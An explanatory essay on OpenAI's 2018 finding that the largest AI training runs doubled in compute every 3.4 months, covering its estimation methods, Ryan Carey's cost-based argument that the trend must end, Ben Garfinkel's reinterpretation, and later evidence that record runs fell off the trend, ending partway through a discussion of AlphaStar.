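# The 2018 estimate that AI training compute doubles every 3.4 months, and what became of it

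## What OpenAI measured and claimed in 2018

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of numerical parameters. Training is the process in which a computer adjusts these parameters step by step until the network does well on a body of examples. It consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, and training compute is the number of these operations in a model's final training run. Researchers follow training compute because it is one of the few inputs to AI progress they can count, and because larger runs have tended to produce better systems.

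On 16 May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, reported in the blog post *AI and compute* that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Within two months Ryan Carey argued, in a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, that the rising cost of such runs would end the trend in 3.5 to 10 years. The largest runs stopped following the trend at about the time OpenAI published its estimate, and later work on larger datasets puts the long-run doubling time nearer six months. Whether cost was the reason is harder to establish and depends partly on how good the original estimate was.

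### Units and doubling times

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. Training runs involve so many operations that Amodei and Hernandez used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds). That comes to about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, which they rounded to 10^20. They compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time to give a quantity.

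A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, which is about 11.5 for 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez described the trend as "roughly a factor of 10 each year", which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months. The difference compounds over five years to growth by a factor of about 205,000 at the 3.4-month rate, compared with 100,000 at tenfold a year. Amodei and Hernandez compared the trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

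### The fifteen systems

The post's chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots the training compute of fifteen systems against time. Compute is on a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. AlexNet, the image classifier whose win in the 2012 ImageNet competition turned the field toward neural networks, is at the lower left. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs from the DeepMind laboratory that learned board games by playing against themselves, are at the upper right. The systems between them include more image classifiers (such as VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNets and Xception), systems for translation and speech recognition, DeepMind's Atari-playing DQN, an OpenAI program for the video game Dota 2, and Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in which one program designed networks by training thousands of candidates.

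Amodei and Hernandez included only results that were relatively well known, that had used a lot of compute for their time, and whose authors had disclosed enough to estimate that compute. They set no numerical cut-offs, so another researcher who applied these conditions in good faith could have drawn up a somewhat different list.

The second condition matters most to the slope. It limits the chart to the upper edge of the field, so the trend describes the largest users of compute, not typical projects. OpenAI acknowledged this in an appendix listing important results that needed very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, some 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero a few months later. Generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, used less than 0.006. The condition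 on disclosure could make the chart understate the largest runs, because it leaves out any large commercial run that a company kept to itself. Amodei and Hernandez thought runs on that scale might already be happening in production.

OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre, because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Total computing capacity could grow a great deal without any one training run growing, since both hardware and algorithms limited how many chips could usefully work on the same network.

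OpenAI also used that limit on parallel work to explain the growth. Before 2012 few people used graphics processing units (GPUs, video-game chips that perform many operations at once) for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second, for totals of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016 the large results used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were also faster, and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, but spreading the training data over still more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017 researchers raised the limit by processing examples in very large batches, searching over many network designs at once, or having a game-playing program generate its own training data through search. Specialised chips, such as Google's tensor processing units, and faster connections between chips also helped.

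Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and less to better chips. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Hernandez attributed about 40,000-fold growth between 2012 and 2018 to higher spending and about eightfold to hardware that did more per dollar. Multiplied together, these give 320,000-fold growth, which matches the headline figure. He was recalling these estimates five years later, but if they are even roughly right, the 3.4-month trend came mostly from increased spending.

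### Two ways to estimate a training run

Few papers of the period reported their training compute, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated it. They used two methods, and AlexNet shows how both work.

The first is to count the operations that the network's design requires. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times. One forward pass, in which the network computes its answer for a single image, takes about 0.75 billion add-multiply pairs. Each pair is two operations, hence a factor of 2. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and the two passes together cost about three times the forward pass alone. So the total is

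1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3.

OpenAI gives the product as 470 × 10^15 operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The rounded inputs actually multiply to 486 × 10^15, so the original calculation presumably carried more digits.)

The second method estimates compute from hardware speed and training time. AlexNet took "between five and six days" to train on two GTX 580 graphics cards, according to its paper. Each card has a theoretical peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second. No real program sustains that speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed a third of it. Their estimate is 2 cards × 0.00158 petaflops × 5.5 days × 0.33, which they give as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days after rounding.

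The two figures differ by 7 per cent, which is closer agreement than the inputs justify. The assumed one-third utilization is a rule of thumb from OpenAI's own experience (for CPUs it used 17 per cent), and the training time is uncertain by nearly a tenth either way. OpenAI warned that the GPU-time method could easily be wrong by a factor of 2. It counted operations directly for most papers and used GPU time for a significant minority, and in most cases it also checked with the papers' authors. It aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3.

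The table lists the twelve charted systems that have published estimates. All the estimates are OpenAI's except the one for AlphaGo Zero, which comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). The dates are of first publication, except for AlexNet's, which is the date of the competition.

| System | Date | By counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | By GPU time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
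| Dropout | July 2012 | – | 0.0021 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | November 2013 | – | 0.0062 |
| DQN | December 2013 | 0.000027 | – |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | September 2014 | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ResNets | December 2015 | 0.117 | – |
| Neural Machine Translation | September 2016 | – | 79 |
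| Xception | October 2016 | – | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 22 | 31 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 (method not stated) | – |

Five systems have both estimates, and the widest gap between the two, for Neural Architecture Search, is a factor of 1.4. A later independent estimate also supports the Neural Architecture Search figure. *Training cluster size*, from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 2.2 × 10^21 operations for the same run, or about 25 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's inputs for Seq2Seq multiply to 0.13 petaflop/s-days, about 50% more than its printed result of 0.085 but still within the stated error.

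Other entries involve more judgement than the error band suggests. The published run of Google's Neural Machine Translation system used only about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but Amodei and Hernandez wanted a figure for the production model, which was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data in one pass instead of ten. That implied 10 to 100 times as much compute, and they multiplied by the geometric mean, 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. The true value could be anywhere from 24 to 240. The entry for Neural Architecture Search adds up the training of 12,800 candidate networks, which is a fair count of the compute the project used but not of the compute "used to train a single model", which the post set out to measure.

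The same question of what to include matters much more for AlphaZero. OpenAI treated AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero together as the most visible examples of massive parallelism. Epoch AI puts AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20 operations, which is little more than one petaflop/s-day and less than a thousandth of the figure for AlphaGo Zero. The gap probably reflects a difference in definition. Nearly all the hardware in these projects went into playing the games from which the network learned, so an estimate that leaves out this self-play will be far smaller than one that includes it. Both measures are defensible, but the top of OpenAI's chart is as high as it is only if self-play is counted.

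### Checking the 3.4 months

The endpoints alone nearly reproduce the 3.4-month doubling time of OpenAI's fitted line. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train in September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 in October 2017. That is an increase by a factor of about 320,000, or 18.3 doublings, in 61 months, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 months.

If the compute estimates for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were each off by a factor of 3, the stated error, in opposite directions, the ratio between them would change by a factor of 9, or 3.2 doublings. The doubling time would then fall between 2.8 and 4.0 months. Errors of this size could not have turned a six-month doubling time into a 3.4-month one, because the two systems' training compute differs by more than five orders of magnitude.

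The choice of systems matters more, because growth over the five years was very uneven. From AlexNet to Deep Speech 2 at the end of 2015, training compute rose about 55-fold in 39 months, a doubling every 6.7 months. From Deep Speech 2 to AlphaGo Zero it rose 6,200-fold in 22 months, a doubling every 1.7 months, so about two thirds of all the doublings came in those 22 months.

A regression uses all the systems, but in this case its result is also sensitive to the endpoints. An ordinary least-squares line through the twelve systems in the table (using the operation count wherever there is one) gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's figure for its full fifteen. Without AlphaGo Zero, the line gives about 3.7 months. DQN, near the start of the period, has nearly as much influence. It used some 200 times less compute than AlexNet, more than a year later, and it is hard to see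 how it met the condition of having used a lot for its time. In a comment that Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) collected the day after the post, Quartz journalist Dave Gershgorn remarked on what an outlier it was. A line without DQN gives 3.6 months, and one without either DQN or AlphaGo Zero gives 4.1, or growth of about 7.5 times a year instead of 11.5. If the line stops at the end of 2015, the doubling time is 5.6 months.

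This sensitivity does not make the estimate wrong as a description of 2012 to 2017, but it matters for extrapolation. A later re-analysis of the same years, with about twice as many systems, found a doubling time within half a month of OpenAI's. A straight line on a logarithmic chart suggests one process running at a constant rate, but a moderate trend followed by a two-year jump fits the data at least as well. The jump came when a few wealthy laboratories learned to use hundreds or thousands of chips on one problem, and there is no particular reason to expect another like it. The 2018 data had fifteen points, only six of them in the steep part, which was too few to distinguish between the two readings.

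Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher of the teaching group fast.ai, raised a different objection, about causes. He told readers of Synced's report that OpenAI had the matter "totally backwards", because technical people use whatever machines they can get, and the chart recorded only that deep learning researchers had been getting more of them. Hernandez later conceded part of this in a long interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said the measurement did not settle whether compute mattered more than better algorithms or more data, and showed only that compute deserved attention and was easy to measure. Howard's reading is if anything more worrying for a forecast of compute itself, because it implies that the trend's future depended on the supply of machines and money.

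### What OpenAI expected to happen next

Amodei and Hernandez thought that the growth could continue through improvements in both hardware and parallelism. Many start-ups were designing AI chips, and some promised large gains in operations per watt, and so roughly per dollar, within one or two years. Engineers might also get the same number of operations for less money just by reconfiguring existing hardware. Several recent methods for increasing parallelism could in principle be combined. For example, a search over many network designs could train each design on many chips, and the two gains would multiply.

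They also thought companies could spend more on training. They believed the largest runs of the day used hardware that cost "single digit millions of dollars" to buy. The amortized cost, meaning the share of the purchase price that one run uses up, was much lower because the same chips go on to do other work. Most neural-network computing in 2018 was inference, the running of finished models for users, and a company with many inference chips could switch some of them to training or afford to buy more. Hernandez told Koehler that in about 2013 or 2014, Google calculated that it would have to double its data centres to run speech models if about a fifth of its searches came in by voice. A company facing that expense can easily justify spending a good deal on training.

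OpenAI expected two limits on this growth. Cost would eventually stop the growth in parallelism, and physics would stop the growth in chip efficiency. But OpenAI put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". It said the trend could continue for "several more years" given enough economic incentive.

If compute doubled every 3.4 months and its price stayed the same, spending on one machine would grow from $5 million to $1 trillion, the entire world's hardware budget, in five years. That is a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. A tenfold fall in prices would add only another 11 months. The practical limit had to come sooner, because nobody would spend the whole budget on one training run. Amodei and Hernandez did not do this calculation in the post. Carey did a version of it in July, with explicit assumptions about prices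 and about the most that a company or a government would pay.

OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the 3.4-month doubling trend would *not* continue in the short term, and that past trends could not show how long it would last. People have often remembered this as a prediction that the trend would continue, but OpenAI gave no end date and no probability. A forecast in this form is almost impossible to refute, but it was enough for the post's argument that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability was reason to start work on safety and malicious uses.

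### The correction and the 2019 addendum

OpenAI's post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, against 18 months for Moore's law, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), dated 17 May, quotes this opening and the chart's caption, which put the line of best fit at 3.43 months. At some point OpenAI changed the doubling time to 3.4 months, the Moore's law figure to two years, and the 12-fold increase to sevenfold. A copy of the revised sentence at OpenAI has a footnote marker labelled as a correction.

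The change made little difference to the trend. A doubling time of 3.5 months means growth of 10.8 times a year, and one of 3.4 months means 11.5 times. Over five years the difference compounds to about 40 per cent, well within the uncertainty of any single point on the chart. The change explains why Carey and the first press reports use 3.5, while most later writers use 3.4.

In November 2019 OpenAI extended the analysis backwards. Karen Hao reported the update in MIT Technology Review on 11 November, under the headline that the need for computing power was growing seven times faster than before (Hao 2019). The addendum, written by Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever with the original authors, added about ten older learning systems. These ranged from the perceptron of 1959 (an early machine that learned to tell simple patterns apart) through LeNet-5, a reader of handwritten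 digits from the 1990s, to networks trained shortly before AlexNet. The method was the same, but old papers often leave out hardware details, and the authors claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for this period.

OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after 2012. The phrase "seven times faster" refers to the ratio of those doubling times. The difference in annual growth is much larger, with compute multiplying by 1.4 per year in the first period and by 11.5 in the second. At the older pace, the eighteen doublings from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have taken 36 years.

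For half a century before 2012, the amount of compute that researchers used for training seems to have grown only as fast as computers became cheaper, with little effect from the booms and slumps in AI funding. (The addendum covers only systems that learn, so it leaves out the hand-written expert systems that absorbed much of the money in the 1980s.) OpenAI thought the trend probably changed in 2012 because of a combination of what had been technically possible and what people had been willing to spend. Hernandez told Koehler that earlier systems had never been capable enough to make anyone want to keep raising the investment, and that AlexNet changed this. Spending then grew faster than the number of researchers could, because training a researcher takes years, while data centres and gaming machines full of suitable chips already existed.

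If that is right, then part of the growth after 2012 was a one-off catch-up, as training moved from a desktop machine to the scale that existing hardware and budgets already allowed. After that, further growth would have to come from new spending or cheaper chips. OpenAI did not draw this conclusion. In the addendum, it described itself as "very uncertain" about the future, then repeated that it was difficult to be confident the rapid increase would stop and that it saw many reasons the increase could continue. It advised governments to consider more funding for academic research, arguing that some kinds of AI work were becoming too expensive for universities.

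The addendum's one weakness as evidence for this outlook was that it added only old data. The text spoke of a modern era running "from 2012 to now", but the extended chart still ended with AlphaZero, from December 2017, so it did not test the 3.4-month line against the two years that had passed since.

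## The 2018 argument that cost would end the trend

OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the growth of training runs but did not say when. Carey gave an estimate on 10 July 2018, eight weeks after OpenAI's post. His calculation needs three quantities: how fast the cost of the largest run is rising, what the largest run costs now, and the spending ceiling, which is the most anyone could spend on a single run. If the cost rises tenfold every T years and the ceiling is R times the present cost, the trend reaches the ceiling after T × log10(R) years, because log10(R) is the number of tenfold rises between the two amounts.

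### How fast the cost was rising

Carey used the growth rate that OpenAI first published, a doubling every 3.5 months. A tenfold rise takes 3.32 doublings, so compute grew tenfold every 11.6 months, or 0.97 years. The cost of a run rises a little more slowly because price-performance, the computation that a dollar buys, also improves.

Carey assumed that compute becomes tenfold cheaper every 4 to 12 years, a range taken from AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017). The faster pace was the average over the previous quarter century. For the slower one, AI Impacts collected graphics cards' launch prices and theoretical peak speeds from Wikipedia, and found that the best value had been improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. As a check, it used archived copies of a list of the best-value cards kept by Passmark, a benchmarking site. After it set aside the cheapest entries as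 probable errors, the rest showed a tenfold improvement every 12 years. AI Impacts acknowledged that many cards had no launch price on record, and that looking for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable would tend to leave believable mistakes in place. The eightfold gain per dollar that Hernandez recalled is equivalent to a tenfold gain in six or seven years, which is within Carey's range.

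The cost of the largest run grows at the rate compute grows minus the rate its price falls, with both measured in orders of magnitude a year. Compute that grows tenfold every 0.97 years grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. A price that falls tenfold in 12 years offsets 0.08 of that, and one that falls tenfold in 4 years offsets 0.25. The cost therefore rises by 0.95 or 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold every 1.05 or 1.28 years.

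Carey's own figures are 1.13 and 1.39 years, and the difference comes from a slip in his third footnote, where he calculates 12/(12 × 0.9689 − 1), which equals 1/(0.9689 − 1/12). This subtracts a rate, 1/12 of a tenfold step a year, from a time, 0.9689 years per step. He needed to convert the time to a rate first. The slip is easy to miss because 0.97 is close to its reciprocal, 1.03. For example, if prices never fell, cost would rise as fast as compute, tenfold in 0.97 years, but the footnote's formula gives 1.03.

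### What AlphaGo Zero cost

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the largest run at that point, at about $10 million. One of his two estimates started from a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the system trained on hardware that cost up to $35 million and was also used for other projects. After allowing for those projects and for costs such as electricity, Carey arrived at $10 million to $30 million.

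His second estimate started from what an outsider would have paid to rent the same chips. The working apparently comes from a blog post of March 2018, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). DeepMind's paper reported 4.9 million games of self-play in 72 hours, with about 0.4 seconds of computation for each move on a machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs). One such machine can make 648,000 moves in 72 hours. The games, at about 211 moves each, came to roughly a billion moves, so DeepMind must have had some 1,600 machines playing at once, or 6,400 TPUs. At Google's rental price of $6.50 an hour per TPU, that comes to about $3 million. But this was the smaller of two runs in the paper. The larger one lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, about six times as many, with a network twice as deep, and the same arithmetic puts it at $35 million. (This $35 million is the price of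 renting chips for one run. It has nothing to do with Hassabis's $35 million, which was the price of buying the hardware.)

Carey guessed that renting the chips cost ten times what they cost Google internally. That lowered his estimate for the final run to around $3 million, and put the whole project, including earlier experiments, at between $3 million and $10 million. His overall estimate of $10 million is where this range meets the one based on the hardware price.

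The true figure may well be lower. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) quotes Google's announcement that a four-chip unit rented for $6.50 an hour. If DeepMind's four TPUs were four single chips, one rented unit would equal a whole machine, and the $35 million would fall to about $9 million. The tenfold discount is uncertain too. In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that cloud computing cost about a hundred times as much as other hardware, and two years later it estimated roughly half that, though for general-purpose machines. With both adjustments, the final run could have cost Google less than $1 million.

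### The ceilings and the years they allow

Carey set the spending ceiling for a company at $20 billion, about a year's research and development budget at Amazon ($22.6 billion) or Google ($16.6 billion). He set it at $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, for the US government, which he thought was probably the richest possible spender.

Carey took the 1 per cent from two precedents. He treated the Manhattan Project as having cost 1 per cent of GDP a year at its peak, but the study he quotes divides the project's entire three-year cost by a single year's GDP. The total is still the better comparison for a ceiling on one training run. He put the other precedent, the Apollo programme, at about 0.5 per cent, citing NASA's spending of $4.5 billion in 1966, when GDP was $815 billion. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University revisited the cost argument in a 2022 policy paper, also called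 *AI and Compute*, and put Apollo's annual expense at 2.2 per cent of GDP, or about $450 billion in today's economy. Using that figure as the government's ceiling would have moved Carey's answer by only about five months.

Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 tenfold increases. At 1.13 to 1.39 years per tenfold increase, a company could keep up with the trend for 3.7 to 4.6 years, which Carey rounded to 3.5 to 4.5. The government could afford one more tenfold increase, so it could keep up for 5 to 6 years. With the footnote corrected, the company could keep up for 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government for 4.5 to 5.5.

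Carey then considered specialised hardware. If it made compute 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the ordinary fall in prices, the trend could continue for three more tenfold steps, or another 3.4 to 4.2 years. Adding 4.2 years to the government's six gives just over ten, the top of the range in his conclusion that economic forces could not sustain the trend beyond 3.5 to 10 years. The corrected rates give a range of 3.5 to 9.3 years, so the error barely affects the conclusion. He wrote that the trend could last beyond a decade only if economic output started growing by a factor of ten or more a year, presumably because of some extremely powerful AI.

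Carey also worked out how large the runs would be by then. If compute kept doubling every 3.5 months for 3.7 years, it would grow about 7,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days, to 1.3 × 10^7 petaflop/s-days, or 1.1 × 10^27 operations, in about 2022. The three-month slip matters more here, because it is almost a whole doubling. By his own premises, a run of that size would cost about $34 billion, well over the company's $20 billion ceiling. If prices fall slowly, $20 billion would buy a run of about 7 × 10^6 petaflop/s-days.

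Carey did not say when the company's 3.7 to 4.6 years begin. They end between spring 2022 and early 2023 if counted from July 2018, and between mid-2021 and mid-2022 if counted from October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. October 2017 is the more consistent choice, since that is when the $10 million run was the largest. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 reply to Carey, also counts from October 2017 and concludes that companies the size of Google and Amazon had only about 2.5 years left.

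### An upper bound on duration

Carey described his figures as upper bounds on how long the trend could last. He wrote that it could halt earlier, either suddenly or gradually, for example if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than people expected. An end in 2019 would therefore fit his argument as well as an end in 2022, and only a trend that outlasted the bound would refute it. An early end would also not show that cost was the cause, since the growth could have stopped for another reason.

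Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had just told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology. Carey pointed out in a footnote that, on this argument, only a government could still afford it at that point, and for at most another year.

However, the trend was likely to end before this bound, which assumes that a company would put its entire research budget into one training run. *On AI and Compute* objects that if total budgets stayed roughly constant, money for larger runs would have to come out of other research, which firms would resist. (Amazon and Google were raising their budgets at the time.) On Carey's premises, with the rate corrected and the clock started in October 2017, the largest run would have to cost $60 million to $90 million by October 2018, $370 million to $790 million by October 2019, and $2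 billion to $7 billion by October 2020. *On AI and Compute* gives a similar figure of roughly $700 million for late 2019. For the trend to continue, somebody would have to be willing to multiply their spending by six to nine every year, starting at once, and the argument doesn't address whether anybody would.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The bound depends on the starting cost and the ceiling only through a logarithm, so even large errors in them have small effects. A tenfold error in either moves the bound by 1.05 to 1.28 years. Errors in the growth rate matter more, because the bound is almost inversely proportional to that rate. The table recalculates the bound with one premise changed at a time, using the corrected formula in every row except the first.

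| Premise changed | Company, $20 billion (years) | US government, $200 billion (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None, as Carey calculated it | 3.7–4.6 | 4.9–6.0 |
| None, with the footnote corrected | 3.5–4.2 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Largest run cost $1 million | 4.5–5.5 | 5.6–6.8 |
| Largest run cost $30 million | 3.0–3.6 | 4.0–4.9 |
| Ceiling ten times lower | 2.4–2.9 | 3.5–4.2 |
| Price of compute never falls | 3.2 | 4.2 |
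| Compute doubles every 4.1 months | 4.1–5.2 | 5.4–6.8 |
| Compute doubles every 6 months | 6.4–9.4 | 8.3–12.2 |

The starting cost was the least certain number in the calculation, but cost would still have ended the trend if that number had been wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the company's research budget grew by 20 per cent a year instead of staying at $20 billion, the company could keep up with the trend for only four to six more months.

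Falling prices matter about as little while compute grows this fast. Lohn and Musser tested this with a different ceiling, the entire US GDP. At constant prices, their version of the 3.4-month line passed that ceiling in June 2026. It passed five months later if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, and eleven months later if it doubled every two years. Even if compute became ten times cheaper every two years, twice the pace of Carey's optimistic case, a company could keep up for only about six years. That faster pace allows for the possibility that chips designed for AI might improve faster than the ordinary graphics cards behind Carey's price trend. When a commenter raised a related point about *On AI and Compute*, its writer conceded that AI chips would probably see quicker gains for a while.

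Lohn and Musser's dates are later than Carey's mainly because they used a lower price for compute and a lower estimate of the trend. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450, Google's cloud rate for a newer chip running at full speed, whereas $10 million for AlphaGo Zero works out to about $5,400 per petaflop/s-day. They also put the trend at about a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, far below what doubling every 3.5 months from AlphaGo Zero would have given. They still expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and thought it might have broken already.

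Lohn and Musser also considered a limit that Carey left out, the number of chips in existence, which would apply even to a buyer with unlimited money. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and thought this was probably too high. Even with that many chips, a single run that kept up with the trend would need every chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025, and a chip lasts only about that long. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, that point would come only a year later.

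The remaining assumption, the growth rate, matters most. Carey took it from OpenAI because he was asking how long OpenAI's trend could last. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero and DQN lengthens the doubling time to 4.1 months, which would add seven months to a year to the company's bound. If compute doubled every six months, spending would need to grow only by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3 a year, and a company would take six to nine years to reach $20 billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates similar growth, about half an order of magnitude a year, for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, though these are a broader group than the record runs. Carey's argument is therefore solid for the 3.4-month trend, but it gives much less reason to expect that growth at half that speed would soon become unaffordable.

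### What fast growth implies about past progress

Carey was concerned with how long the growth could last. In December 2018 Ben Garfinkel, like Carey a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote another guest post for AI Impacts, on what the growth implied about progress so far. He revised it slightly the following February. Many people had read OpenAI's data as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought, and Brockman had used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, might be near. *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (Garfinkel, 2018) argues that the same data support the opposite conclusion.

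He argued that everyone could already see what AI systems were able to do, so OpenAI's post changed only the estimate of how much compute it had taken. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, they must have been overestimating how much progress each increase produced. Someone who had assumed growth at the pace of Moore's law, for instance, would have attributed the advance from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero to fewer than four doublings. It took about eighteen, so each doubling produced about a fifth as much progress as that person supposed.

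Garfinkel's second point relies on Carey. The faster training compute grows, the sooner it must reach financial and physical limits, so people had also been overestimating how long the growth could last. If compute is one of the main drivers of progress, as OpenAI supposed, progress should slow down fairly soon, and AI should be less advanced by then than people had expected.

Garfinkel regarded this as something like the default reading, because people read similar trends in other fields this way. Drug companies worry about "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards), the observation that new drugs have been developed at a steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. Economists have raised the same concern about agriculture and semiconductors. Garfinkel allowed that AI might be different, but he wanted those who treated it differently to give clear reasons.

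In a footnote, Garfinkel sketched how such a reason might go. An optimist would first estimate the least compute that could reproduce the abilities of a human brain, using evidence independent of the recent returns on compute. The optimist would then show that this much compute would become available before the growth ended, and that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that do a large share of what people do. OpenAI's data would then be good news for progress, since that much compute might be available in, say, five years instead of ten. Garfinkel thought it would be very hard to make all three steps convincing. Even if they were, he added, the data would mostly change when near-term AGI would arrive, if it was coming at all, and would do little to make it more likely.

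Carey asked in his post how much compute it would take to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, roughly the time a person takes to grow up. The median of the estimates he used was 10^18 operations a second, or about 7 million petaflop/s-days in total. If compute kept doubling every 3.5 months, the largest training run would reach that in just under 3.5 years, at almost the same time as it reached a company's spending limit. But the estimates ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, depending mostly on how much of the brain's biology the simulation has to include.

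The width of that range is a problem for the optimist. If the lowest estimate is right, the third step fails, because AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that much compute and could play only Go, so compute was clearly not enough without better algorithms. If the highest estimate is right, the second step fails, because the growth ends long before anyone reaches the threshold. The route works only for estimates in between. Carey was aware of part of this, since his comparison assumed a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. He also considered a slower learner that needed 300 years of experience, about as long as a person would take to play the 2.5 million games that AlphaGo Zero needed to become superhuman. That would require another 14 months of growth, taking the total past the company's ceiling.

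*On AI and Compute* defends the optimistic reading with a rough equation in which capability equals compute times algorithm quality. If compute is higher than people thought, they have to revise their estimate of either capability or algorithm quality. Garfinkel holds capability fixed and lowers his estimate of algorithm quality. The reply grants that this is probably the right default, but notes that nobody can measure capability precisely, so part of the revision could be to conclude that existing systems are better than they look. It also favors the lower estimates of the brain's compute, arguing that the higher ones measure the work of simulating a physical brain rather than the useful computation the brain does.

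The disagreement is about how to forecast AI. In a comment on *On AI and Compute*, Garfinkel said he trusted forecasts that extrapolate from researchers' results more than forecasts from compute alone. He argued that people who had extrapolated from results without knowing how fast compute was growing should now expect AGI later, because the growth in compute that partly drove those results was about to end. People who expect AGI when compute crosses a fixed threshold should expect it sooner. Someone replied that Garfinkel would be right if there were a good measure of how far AI was from human ability and people had already known the rate of advance, but did not think such a measure existed.

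Garfinkel also noted that the trend is weak evidence for either side if progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher than on the largest projects. His two corrections depend on how surprising the growth in compute was. If the largest runs were really doubling every six months, each doubling had produced more progress than the 3.4-month figure implied, and the money would last longer.

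## The largest training runs after 2017, set against the 3.4-month line

The most direct test of OpenAI's trend is to look for record runs, those that used more compute than any publicly known run before them. If the trend had continued, someone would have trained a system with twice AlphaGo Zero's compute by early 2018 and one with more than ten times its compute by that October, but nobody published such a run. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, the largest run of 2018 trained ResNeXt-101, an image classifier, with 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about an eighteenth of AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

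In April 2021 Alex Lyzhov, an AI researcher, plotted newer training runs on OpenAI's original chart and found less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021, compared with about ten from 2015 to 2018. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. The largest newer run was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020. Google's chatbot Meena used slightly less compute than AlphaGo Zero, and the largest conventional version of Google's translation model GShard used about a sixth as much as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used less than a thousandth as much.

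Lyzhov estimated the compute for most of these runs from the number of chips, their rated speed and the training time, assuming, as OpenAI had, that chips reach about a third of their rated speed. This method gives fairly stable results when a paper reports all the inputs. For OpenAI's Image GPT, which took 2,500 GPU-days to train, Lyzhov got 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, gives 8.1 × 10^21. The results are much less stable when the developer's description is ambiguous.

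### How much compute AlphaStar used

In January 2019 DeepMind announced AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. An early outside estimate put its training at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A line that starts at AlphaGo Zero and doubles every 3.4 months had reached 3.6 × 10^24 by then, so on this estimate AlphaStar was roughly on trend. Lyzhov's own figure for AlphaStar was 2 × 10^23, a twelfth of the early estimate.

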